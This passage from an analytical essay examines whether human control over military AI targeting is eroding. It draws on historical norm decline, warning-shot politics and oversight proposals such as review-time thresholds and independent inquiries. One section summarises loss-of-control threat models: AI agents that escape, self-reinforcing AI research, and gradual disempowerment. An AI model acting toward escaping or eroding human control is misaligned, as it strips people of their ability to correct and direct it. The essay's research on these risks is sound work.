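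| Step | Review time | Cut from the previous step | Cut from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 min | – | – |
| 1 | 14 min | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9 min 48 s | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 6 min 52 s | 30% | 66% |
| 4 | 4 min 48 s | 30% | 76% |
| 5 | 3 min 22 s | 30% | 83% |
| 6 | 2 min 21 s | 30% | 88% |
| 7 | 1 min 39 s | 30% | 92% |
| 8 | 1 min 9 s | 30% | 94% |

Observers who compare each step only with the one before never object, even though eight steps cut an officer's review time from 20 minutes to 69 seconds. With the same tolerance, they would object at the second step if they compared each step with the original 20 minutes, while the officer still had more than nine minutes.

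Observers could notice the change without remembering the original, though. Two cuts of 30 per cent leave 49 per cent of the starting level, so anyone who compared current practice with that of two versions earlier would also object at the second step. The change goes unnoticed only if observers have very short memories or no access to the records. Both are plausible in armed forces, where officers change posts every few years and targeting logs are secret.

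The example also depends on the steps staying small. An army that went straight from 20 minutes to 20 seconds would cut the time by 98 per cent, and both groups would object at once if they could see it. The change the officers described in Gaza was closer to this sudden cut. The public learned of it about six months after the war began, so secrecy explains the lack of an early alarm better than a shifting baseline does.

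### Research on how norms decline

Political scientists have disagreed for some time about whether norms die. Lesch and Zimmermann list "precedent and deviance" as only one group of explanations for why norms grow stronger or weaker. Others include crises and legal codification.

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, use six case studies to argue that what happens to a challenged norm depends first on whether its challengers are stronger than its defenders. If they are, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. A precise norm in changing surroundings dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope.

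This explanation works fairly well for gas and lasers, where the challengers were weak, and for "military objective", a vague term that governments kept while narrowing the protection it gave. It works less well for submarines. The Protocol of 1936 was precise and conditions were changing fast, so by this explanation it should have disappeared. Navies did stop obeying it, but the judges at Nuremberg declared it valid and no government has replaced it. Its precision also didn't stop German officers from reinterpreting it for several months. Baker raises a similar objection about the norm on bombing, which nearly disappeared in the world wars and then recovered.

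How quickly a norm eroded seems to have depended on the urgency of the military situation. In these cases, the norm's precision doesn't explain the speed. The precise submarine rule gave way in stages in 1939–40 and overnight in 1941, and the vague limit on bombing lasted more than two years in one war and about four months in the next.

Ryder McKeown is more interested in what challengers say. He calls the reversal of an apparently secure norm "norm regress", and his example is the American use of torture after the attacks of September 2001. In *Death to Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), Charli Carpenter reviews his article and highlights his comparison of the Bush administration's tactics with those of the campaign to ban landmines. The campaigners had turned a security question into a humanitarian one, and the administration did the reverse. Carpenter is not convinced that this damaged the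 international norm. McKeown relies heavily on the American public's apathy, and she thinks other governments' reactions would be better evidence.

Few of the military cases involve the kind of public campaign McKeown describes. Nobody argued publicly for ending the prize rules in 1941, and in 1944 the British public was still largely unaware that area bombing had replaced attacks on military targets. Carns's argument for being able to remove the human from the loop comes closer, as does the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" in its contracts with AI companies. If McKeown is right, statements like these should worry supporters of human control more than a secret test does. Carpenter concludes from this that activists who force a government to clarify its policy may push it into openly claiming a right it had only exercised quietly. But the history of bombing suggests that victims fare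 no better when a government keeps quiet about what it is doing.

In *How Norms Die* (2014), Christopher Kutz compares torture with assassination and describes several changes a norm goes through as it dies, though not always in the same order. Officials begin to discuss options that nobody would have raised before. They stop treating the norm as a flat prohibition and weigh it against other goals. Then they treat it as an obstacle to get around, and eventually they stop mentioning it.

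On this scale, the British wording on human control has moved partway from a guarantee towards an option since 2017, but no government has stopped mentioning human control. The word "appropriate" also matters on this scale because it lets officials weigh human judgment against speed from the start.

Kutz argues that professional groups partly insulated from politics are the best guardians of limits on force, but that public panic can overwhelm them. American military interrogators resisted torture, and the British Chiefs of Staff resisted using gas in 1944. But the US Navy's officers planned to abandon the submarine rule while their civilian leaders were still defending it. Professionals seem to guard the limits that fit their own idea of good soldiering, which is close to Legro's view of military culture.

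Percy and Sandholtz argue, against this literature, that norms rarely die and that a violation can even strengthen a norm by provoking others to defend it. The ban on gas is the best evidence for this, since governments tightened it after both the First World War and Iraq's attacks in the 1980s. The rules on bombing also recovered in 1977. Even the American norm against torture partly revived. The Bush administration ended its programme in 2007 and President Obama prohibited such treatment in 2009, although Kutz notes that only a few low-ranking soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had faced criminal punishment.

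A well-established norm probably seldom disappears for good, but it can survive for decades without protecting many people. The submarine rule, for example, still exists even though it failed to save ships' crews. Anyone asking whether to expect restraint in the next war therefore needs to know how well countries comply with a norm while it survives.

### Objections to the comparison

The most serious problem is that these cases were chosen partly by outcome. The submarine and bombing cases are famous because the limits failed so badly, while limits that armies quietly obeyed have left much less of a record. The limits on gas and lasers provide some contrast, but they are famous too, as successes. *Norm Disputes*, a project description from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK), describes a comparison of four highly disputed norms with two that had completely eroded, so its researchers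 also chose cases partly by outcome.

The cases therefore can't show how often norms of restraint erode. A fairer test would follow every restriction that governments adopted in one period, such as at the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, up to the present. The cases are better suited to showing how erosion happens, but even then, a feature that all the failures share is weak evidence of a cause unless the successes lack it. Of the shared features, having much to lose by obeying best separates the failures from the successes. The absence of penalties doesn't separate them, because breaches of the gas ban, one of the successes, also went largely unpunished.

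The table also has fewer independent cases than rows. The submarine, bombing and gas cases mostly come from the same two world wars and the same few governments. The United States appears in most of the rows, and its officers cited the precedent of Japan in 1945 when they proposed to burn Korean cities. Gaza, Iran and Ukraine overlap in time and share some technology. Counting by war and leading power instead of by weapon might give four or five separate cases, too few for any statistical conclusion.

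The sample leans towards wars that governments regarded as desperate or unusually dangerous, and limits might last longer in smaller wars. *International Norm Disputes* found that the relative power of the challengers mattered in its two historical cases, while in its four contemporary cases perceptions of whether institutions were fair drove the shift to attacking a norm itself. The pressures of 1917 or 1940 may therefore be a poor guide to peacetime, but they are still relevant to human control, because its supporters want it to hold in such wars.

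Another objection is that most successful bans apply to a weapon, while human control limits how people decide. The four historical limits fit this distinction. The rules on submarines and bombing required commanders to take certain steps before attacking, and both collapsed. The bans on gas and blinding lasers, which prohibited the weapons themselves, largely held. But submarines and bombing also had higher military value than gas and blinding lasers, so these four cases can't show which difference mattered more.

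The American ban on torture is another useful case. It was categorical, carried criminal penalties and had held for at least 15 years, but it collapsed soon after the attacks of 2001. According to Kutz, 66 per cent of Americans polled that November could not imagine supporting the torture of terrorism suspects, but by 2011 some 53 per cent supported it at least occasionally. A clear prohibition evidently isn't enough when officials believe that obeying it could lead to many deaths. This makes military value look somewhat more important than the form of the rule, although one case from outside combat can't settle the matter.

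### Whether human control was ever an established norm

If people never shared an expectation about how much control to keep, there was nothing to erode. Kutz points out that a person may comply with a norm just because they have no chance to break it. For example, a guest who would drive home drunk stays sober because the host has run out of alcohol. For most of history, armies kept people in charge of choosing targets because no machine could do it, so their long compliance is very weak evidence that they thought human control mattered.

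Better evidence comes from armies that could have relaxed their checks and chose not to. The Israeli army reportedly kept its case-by-case checks until October 2023, although by 2021 it had software that ranked suspects. Ukraine still tells its forces to verify each target. STM's change of emphasis also suggests that the company expected people to disapprove of a drone that hunted by itself. These examples are evidence of a norm that a person should decide whom to kill, but they don't establish a minimum level of checking that every army accepts.

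Bode blames air defence systems and loitering munitions for lowering the standard of human control, and both are widespread. By one estimate she cites, 89 states operate air defence systems. At least 15 armed forces have loitering munitions, and the anti-personnel models that she and a colleague examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours. She expects that armies whose munitions can attack without approval may eventually use that ability.

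The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a closer parallel to air defence than the earlier loss of Challenger. Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had worried about damage to Challenger's seals and written a series of memos about it. There was no similar record for the foam, because NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the design stage and had budgeted for replacing them. Vaughan says NASA had normalised that problem before the first flight. Air defence looks much the same, since low human control was part of the design.

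"Erosion" is a better description for attacks on people and buildings on the ground, because some armies had demanding procedures for these attacks and reportedly loosened them. But those procedures were specific to each army and mostly secret, so diplomats have no agreed baseline for measuring how far they have been loosened.

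## Whether to wait for a warning shot

Armies can loosen their procedures for years without outsiders noticing, so supporters of human control might do better to save their effort until something goes obviously wrong. The serious version of this strategy is to prepare proposals now and expect governments to adopt them only after a clear event forces them to pay attention.

### The case for waiting

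A defence minister who learns that officers spend less time on each target than they did last year can put off acting while dealing with more urgent problems. But if software sends a missile into a crowded hospital, and everyone can see that the software was at fault, the minister has to respond. A proposal that officials would have ignored a month earlier may then pass. Campaigning hard before the event could even do harm, because if campaigners call every small incident a disaster, people may have stopped listening by the time a real one happens.

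Political scientists call this a focusing event, a term that John Kingdon introduced in 1984. In his theory, policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood come together, which happens rarely and briefly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that harms a particular place or group or shows that harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time.

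The 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill on the Alaskan coast is a good example. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the spill ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

Writers on AI safety have taken up the idea. *You (Yes You) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* says many people in AI policy assume a crisis will eventually change what is politically possible, and urges them to have detailed plans ready. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm draws on Kingdon to argue that the groups with the most influence over new laws are those that already have finished proposals and the contacts to get them heard. *Preparing for a warning shot* says a catastrophe with no earlier public failure, which older writing on AI risk often assumed, now seems less likely, partly because AI systems have turned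 out to be very good at some tasks and poor at others. It recommends preparing for ambiguous incidents in particular.

Research on focusing events also gives reasons for doubt. DeLeo and colleagues report that a single event seldom opens a window for new policy, and that several similar experiences are more often needed. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation. In a 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland writes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create new policies by itself.

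Military AI is already moving towards more automation, and an accident could speed that up. The US Navy, for example, loosened its rules on opening fire after the attack on the frigate Stark. Most of the research also concerns American domestic policy, where a majority in Congress can pass a law. An international rule needs the consent of other governments, possibly including the one that caused the accident.

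### The hotline and the test ban after the Cuban missile crisis

The best precedent for waiting for a warning shot comes from the Cold War. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and within ten months they had signed two agreements.

The first, of 20 June 1963, set up the hotline, a permanent link between the two governments for emergencies. It ran by telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it "no coincidence" that this came months after the crisis. But the idea predated the crisis. According to the State Department's history of the agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications"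 between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal in July. Both proposals were part of sweeping disarmament plans that had little chance of success. After the crisis, the United States suggested agreeing on the link separately.

The second agreement, signed by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. It also had a long history, which *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces through declassified American documents. In 1954, fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to one man's death. This was a fairly clear warning shot about fallout, but the treaty came nine years later.

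The governments had spent much of that time trying to ban all tests. They could not agree on how often foreign inspectors could visit a country to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion. The Americans once wanted 20 inspections a year and came down to eight or ten, and President Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. The crisis made both sides more eager for a treaty but did not settle this dispute. In the summer of 1963 they turned to a narrower ban that still allowed underground tests, which the United States had suggested in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

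These agreements support the claim that a frightening event can help a prepared proposal pass. They also suggest that the event was not enough on its own, since diplomats had already done years of work and both leaders wanted an agreement. Kennedy hoped a test ban would help stop China and other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Both agreements also required little military sacrifice. The hotline limited no weapons, and the test ban let both countries continue developing weapons through underground tests, which they did routinely. France and China did not join the ban and tested in the atmosphere. An equivalent for military AI might be a direct line for reporting drone malfunctions. That could prevent a war, but it would not make officers spend longer reviewing targets.

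### The Baruch Plan after Hiroshima

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed what a new weapon could do, and nobody disputed the cause. Less than a year later, on 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch asked the UN Atomic Energy Commission to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

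The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that 10 of the commission's 12 members voted for the report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as "a dead letter by early 1947".

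A better-drafted plan might have failed too. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb the same month Hiroshima was bombed. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative in the talks, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Hiroshima frightened people, but it also showed governments that the weapon worked and that a rival had it.

A military AI disaster could have the same double effect. If a swarm of autonomous drones destroyed an air base and also killed several hundred civilians nearby, humanitarian lawyers would see an argument for a ban, while many generals would see an air base destroyed at low cost. The hotline suited both rivals, but the Baruch Plan required one of them to stop trying to catch up. Limits on targeting software look more like the Baruch Plan to any army that believes it is behind.

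### Soares and the lesson of the pandemic

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, made the best-known argument against relying on warning shots. His *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) uses COVID-19 as a test case. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and some experts had long warned about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Few researchers had a direct interest in that work, and governments funded much of it. Yet by 2022 there was nothing close to a global ban on it. Soares concluded that governments would do even worse with AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

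He had some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers would hold more senior posts by the next crisis, but doubted that they would have much effect even in those posts.

Readers objected that Soares had picked one bad example. Governments transformed aviation security after the attacks of September 2001. They also paid to repair computers before the year 2000, and the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The last two examples count against Soares's argument, but they don't support waiting either, because governments acted without needing a disaster first.

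Later events have also weakened his example. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. But both steps came more than five years after the outbreak, the agreement cannot be enforced, and the United States is not part of it. Soares was too pessimistic if he meant that governments would never respond, but he was closer to the truth about how slow and partial the response would be. A slow response is a serious problem when armies replace their software every few months.

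His comparison is still an imperfect guide to military AI. People disagreed about whether a laboratory had caused the pandemic, so it was a poor test of how governments respond to a well-understood accident. On the other hand, virologists had no reason to fear that an enemy army would defeat them if they stopped their research.

### Three conditions and an illustrative calculation

Waiting for a warning shot can work only if the event comes before armed forces depend on the practice. People must also recognise it as a warning and trace it to its cause, and governments must then respond with a binding rule.

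If the first condition has a probability of 0.6, the second 0.4 given the first, and the third 0.3 given both, the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 7 per cent. These values are illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate them. Raising them to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 gives about 34 per cent, and lowering them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gives less than 1 per cent.

The calculation is more useful for comparing the conditions:

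| Assumption | Chance that the strategy works |
|---|---|
| All three values as above | 7% |
| The event is certain to come early enough | 12% |
| People are certain to recognise it and trace the cause | 18% |
| Governments are certain to respond with a binding rule | 24% |

A binding response comes out as the most important condition only because it started with the lowest value. The historical cases give some support for that low value. Everyone knew within days who had sunk the Lusitania, and the promises that followed lasted less than two years. Investigators established most of what happened when the Vincennes shot down an airliner, and the navy redesigned its displays. Incidents with clear causes have often led to apologies, technical repairs or temporary concessions, and much less often to binding rules.

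The second condition, tracing the cause, is harder to meet with military AI than with most earlier weapons. A reply to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". What alarms one person may look to another like a minor bug that an engineer can fix. Nine months after the Minab school strike, for example, people still disagreed about whether AI had contributed to it. Weak evidence also gives reluctant governments an excuse not to act, so the third condition, a binding response, depends partly on the second. If better records raised the chance of tracing the cause from 40 to 80 per cent, and this in turn raised the chance of a binding response from 30 to 40 per cent, the chance of meeting all the conditions would rise from 7 to 19 per cent. A binding response therefore probably matters most, but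 keeping good records may be the most practical way to make one more likely.

Whether the first condition holds depends on the technology. Drones that choose their own targets are apparently still experimental in Ukraine, so an accident with one could come early enough. An accident with software that recommends targets may already be too late, since Maven has replaced several of the Pentagon's older systems.

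One objection is that there will be more than one event. Five independent chances of 7.2 per cent each would give a 31 per cent chance of at least one success. But the chances are not independent, since a government that blocks a treaty after one accident will probably block it after the next. Armies will also depend more on the software by the time of later events. However, the finding that windows open after repeated experience suggests that the calculation could be too pessimistic about the fourth or fifth accident.

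A larger warning shot isn't necessarily more useful. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a severe pandemic made with the help of AI could leave society too burdened to govern AI. The military equivalent is an accident that starts a war. If the false AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship had led to an exchange of fire, both governments might have wanted faster targeting software rather than stricter rules.

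### The thirteen weeks before the Geneva decision

Events in 2026 were a small test of the strategy. On 24 August the *New York Times* published its investigation of the Zaporizhzhia petrol station strike. Other outlets repeated the story within a day, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). About thirteen weeks later, the members of the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

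The timing was nearly ideal for the treaty's supporters. Diplomats had a detailed draft and a date for the decision, and the press had named victims. The conference still agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, which may or may not be binding. The strategy has so far failed on the third condition.

The strike also did not meet part of Birkland's definition. People in Zaporizhzhia knew about the explosion at once, but the public did not learn about the software for another seven weeks. By then the strike was one of many Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities, and most of those attacks had killed people without AI.

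One case under a consensus rule cannot show that warning shots fail to persuade governments, because the outcome depends on the most reluctant member. Here that member was the country that had launched the drone, and the other 127 parties could all have changed their minds without changing the result. The number of states that backed a binding instrument during the conference does not show whether the strike persuaded any of them, because no comparable count is available from the weeks before 24 August. Without the strike, the result might have been the same or worse.

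A better test would compare what each government said before and after the report, or look at a vote that no single country could block. It would also allow more time, since the hotline took eight months and Congress took well over a year to pass the Oil Pollution Act. Birkland has argued that the effects of an event show within about two years. That period ends in August 2028 for the Zaporizhzhia report, the same year the new CCW instrument is due.

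### Theories of gradual loss of control

Some writers on AI risk doubt that the worst outcome would begin with a recognisable event. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call their version gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that, as AI takes over more work, incentives could lead the economy, culture and states each to stop serving human preferences. Companies and governments have relied on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably content. That reason would weaken if they no longer needed people in these roles, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

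The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The accumulative kind may end in a dramatic event, but too late for it to serve as a warning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar division and lists unemployment, concentrated power and growing dependence on AI among the accumulative risks.

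*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists three ways of losing control: AI agents that escape, self-reinforcing AI research, and "erosion of control". Its authors are closer to military planners than the other authors are. They consider AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to a country's strength, and say that keeping meaningful human control over AI-assisted command requires constant adjustment. Their main proposal is that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. This might work against a large, visible project, but it is less useful against erosion that each army causes in its own command posts.

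Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control gradually, that systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause the loss, and that it can happen without any AI gaining control in their place. This fits several of the military cases well. A Patriot crew held formal authority but had only a minute to decide, which was too little time to use that authority. At Minab, commanders could still choose their goals, but they relied on information that was years out of date.

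The military evidence supports part of these theories. Armies under pressure from an enemy handed over to machines work that they had once wanted people to do. They often kept a person formally in charge, which made the change harder to see. Warnings from exercises and accidents seldom reversed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect roughly the same mechanisms in the wider economy, where competition is less violent but constant.

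This evidence offers much less support for the claim that people could not take control back. The US Army restricted Patriot crews after the deaths of 2003, Israel reportedly stopped using Lavender's lists against junior suspects, and governments tightened the law on bombing in 1977. In all these cases people still controlled the machines and changed course when they wanted to. Most of the harm also fell on people other than those using the systems. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds may be careless with another person's life, but the army can still pursue its own goals. A better test of gradual disempowerment would be whether a government that wanted to stop using a system could still fight or collect taxes without it.

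### Thresholds and published figures

Governments can take some measures without waiting for a disaster. The simplest is to record how an army works now and decide in advance how large a change will trigger a review. If officers now spend 20 minutes on each target, the rule might bar the army from extending the software to new tasks once the typical time falls below ten minutes. In the earlier example of shrinking review times, this rule would take effect at the second update. Human Rights Watch makes a similar but less exact recommendation, urging governments to state in their military doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection as they adopt AI.

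Proposals for civilian AI offer some useful details. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would have AI companies decide in advance which events count as incidents and report them promptly to a government agency. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to European rules for banks and other financial firms, under which computer failures with the same root cause can be counted together. Counting this way would suit military AI, where one mistaken identification may look trivial but fifty from the same fault would not. But the study notes that no earlier work had tested such criteria on real incidents, so there is little evidence that they would catch the incidents they are meant to catch.

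The main objection is that the army would set the threshold, measure its own performance and decide whether to obey. In a war, a minister would probably waive the rule just when it began to matter. Officers could also satisfy a ten-minute minimum by leaving a file open while they did something else. Requiring that the legislature be told of every waiver would help with the first problem. Congress must already be told of changes to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The second problem calls for more than one measure.

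The rejection rate, the share of proposed targets that officers turn down, is an obvious addition. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and officers reject ten. Even if every rejection is correct, they have approved 90 mistakes. An outsider who knew only that the rejection rate was 1 per cent could not tell whether the software was excellent or the officers were inattentive. An army could find out by mixing known false targets into training exercises and recording how many its officers catch.

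Armed forces will object that these figures help the enemy, which is a fair objection to publishing current figures for each type of target. An opponent who knew that officers took four minutes to approve a strike would know how often to move a missile launcher. The objection is much weaker against an annual average released some months later, or detailed figures that a parliamentary committee sees in private. The White House announced how many targets American forces had struck in Iran, and the average time spent checking them would have given Iran little extra information. Secrecy is a bigger problem with governments that publish nothing and have no legislature able to demand the figures. A country that does publish may also look worse than one that hides its record.

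### Independent inquiries

Civil aviation investigators work independently of airlines and of any prosecution, and they look into near misses as well as crashes. A similar body for military AI could examine a random sample of strikes each year, including those nobody had complained about. Its most important power would be access to records, such as what the software displayed, who approved the target and how long they took. The body would raise the chance of finding the cause when a strike goes wrong, and its random sampling could reveal a decline in checking before any large accident.

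Armed forces mostly investigate themselves. British investigators disclosed more about the Patriot that shot down a British jet than the Pentagon has about the Minab school. But Britain was an ally whose airmen had died, and the families in Minab had no comparable investigator with access to American records.

The main weakness of inquiries is that governments may refuse to take part. Additional Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, but it generally needs the consent of the governments involved, and governments have hardly ever used it. Russia is unlikely to hand over the software from its drones. A national body is more realistic in a democracy, but it would need staff with security clearances, many of whom would come from the armed forces they were investigating. It would also have to rely on logs designed by the army's own suppliers. Inquiries are probably still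 worth having, because even a partial record would give later critics a baseline.

### A moratorium on AI in targeting

Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots want governments to go further and immediately stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The pause would last until governments excluded unreliable data and data gathered in breach of human rights, kept the speed and number of decisions within what users can mentally handle, and made sure that approval was not automatic in practice. The systems would also have to be predictable, reliable and explainable. The proposal would cover the decision-support software that the CCW talks largely leave out, and it would put the burden of proof on the armies that want to use that software.

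One difficulty is that the same pause would apply to a program that picks out radar stations in a desert and one that picks out men in apartment blocks, though the second is far more dangerous to civilians. The conditions also leave a lot to interpretation, and the proposal doesn't name anyone to decide when governments have met them.

An army at war would have a more basic objection, that its enemy might not stop. For comparison, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted their nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted nearly three years. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. Burr and Montford write that the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The pause gave diplomats time but did not reduce either side's wish to test.

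That moratorium was also easier to verify than one on AI would be. A meeting of experts in 1958 concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton. Monitoring of that kind could not show whether an officer had taken a target from a program or from a colleague. A worldwide moratorium on AI therefore looks unlikely to last. A narrower pause, on software that proposes individual people as targets in places where civilians live, would require armies to give up less and might appeal to some governments, though outsiders would find it just as hard to verify.

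### Treaties outside the CCW

Governments that cannot get a treaty by consensus can write one without the countries that object. They have done this twice for weapons that the CCW had failed to ban. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited other governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines and sign it by the end of 1997, and 122 countries signed that December. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's members failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations. That process produced a treaty in about 15 months, and 94 countries signed it in December 2008.

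Neither treaty depended on a single shocking event, although Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 helped the second. Mines had injured farmers and children for decades, while doctors, deminers and survivors gathered evidence of the harm. This history is closer to the repeated experience that DeLeo and colleagues describe than to one clear warning.

The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. The landmine ban still led most countries that had made anti-personnel mines to stop, and it nearly ended the legal trade. But the limits have weakened under military pressure. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, which broke neither country's treaty obligations. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and five countries that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, began to withdraw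 from the landmine treaty.

The countries that stayed out of the landmine treaty would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons at first, and their absence would matter more. Landmines were cheap, widespread and of limited value to the strongest armies, while the countries most likely to stay outside this treaty are also developing the most advanced systems. Controls on parts would not make up for their absence. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not on sale in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that it was available through resale markets.

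Supporters can answer that a treaty among willing states could still set a minimum level of human control, which the CCW has not managed to do. It would bind European arms makers if France and Germany joined, and allies who wanted to fight alongside them would have to take account of its rules. It would also give human control the written, dated standard it has lacked. Moving the talks could give Russia and the United States an excuse to abandon the CCW, where they at least have to explain their objections. Losing that forum would matter less now than a year earlier, because "negotiate" has since been changed to "elaborate".
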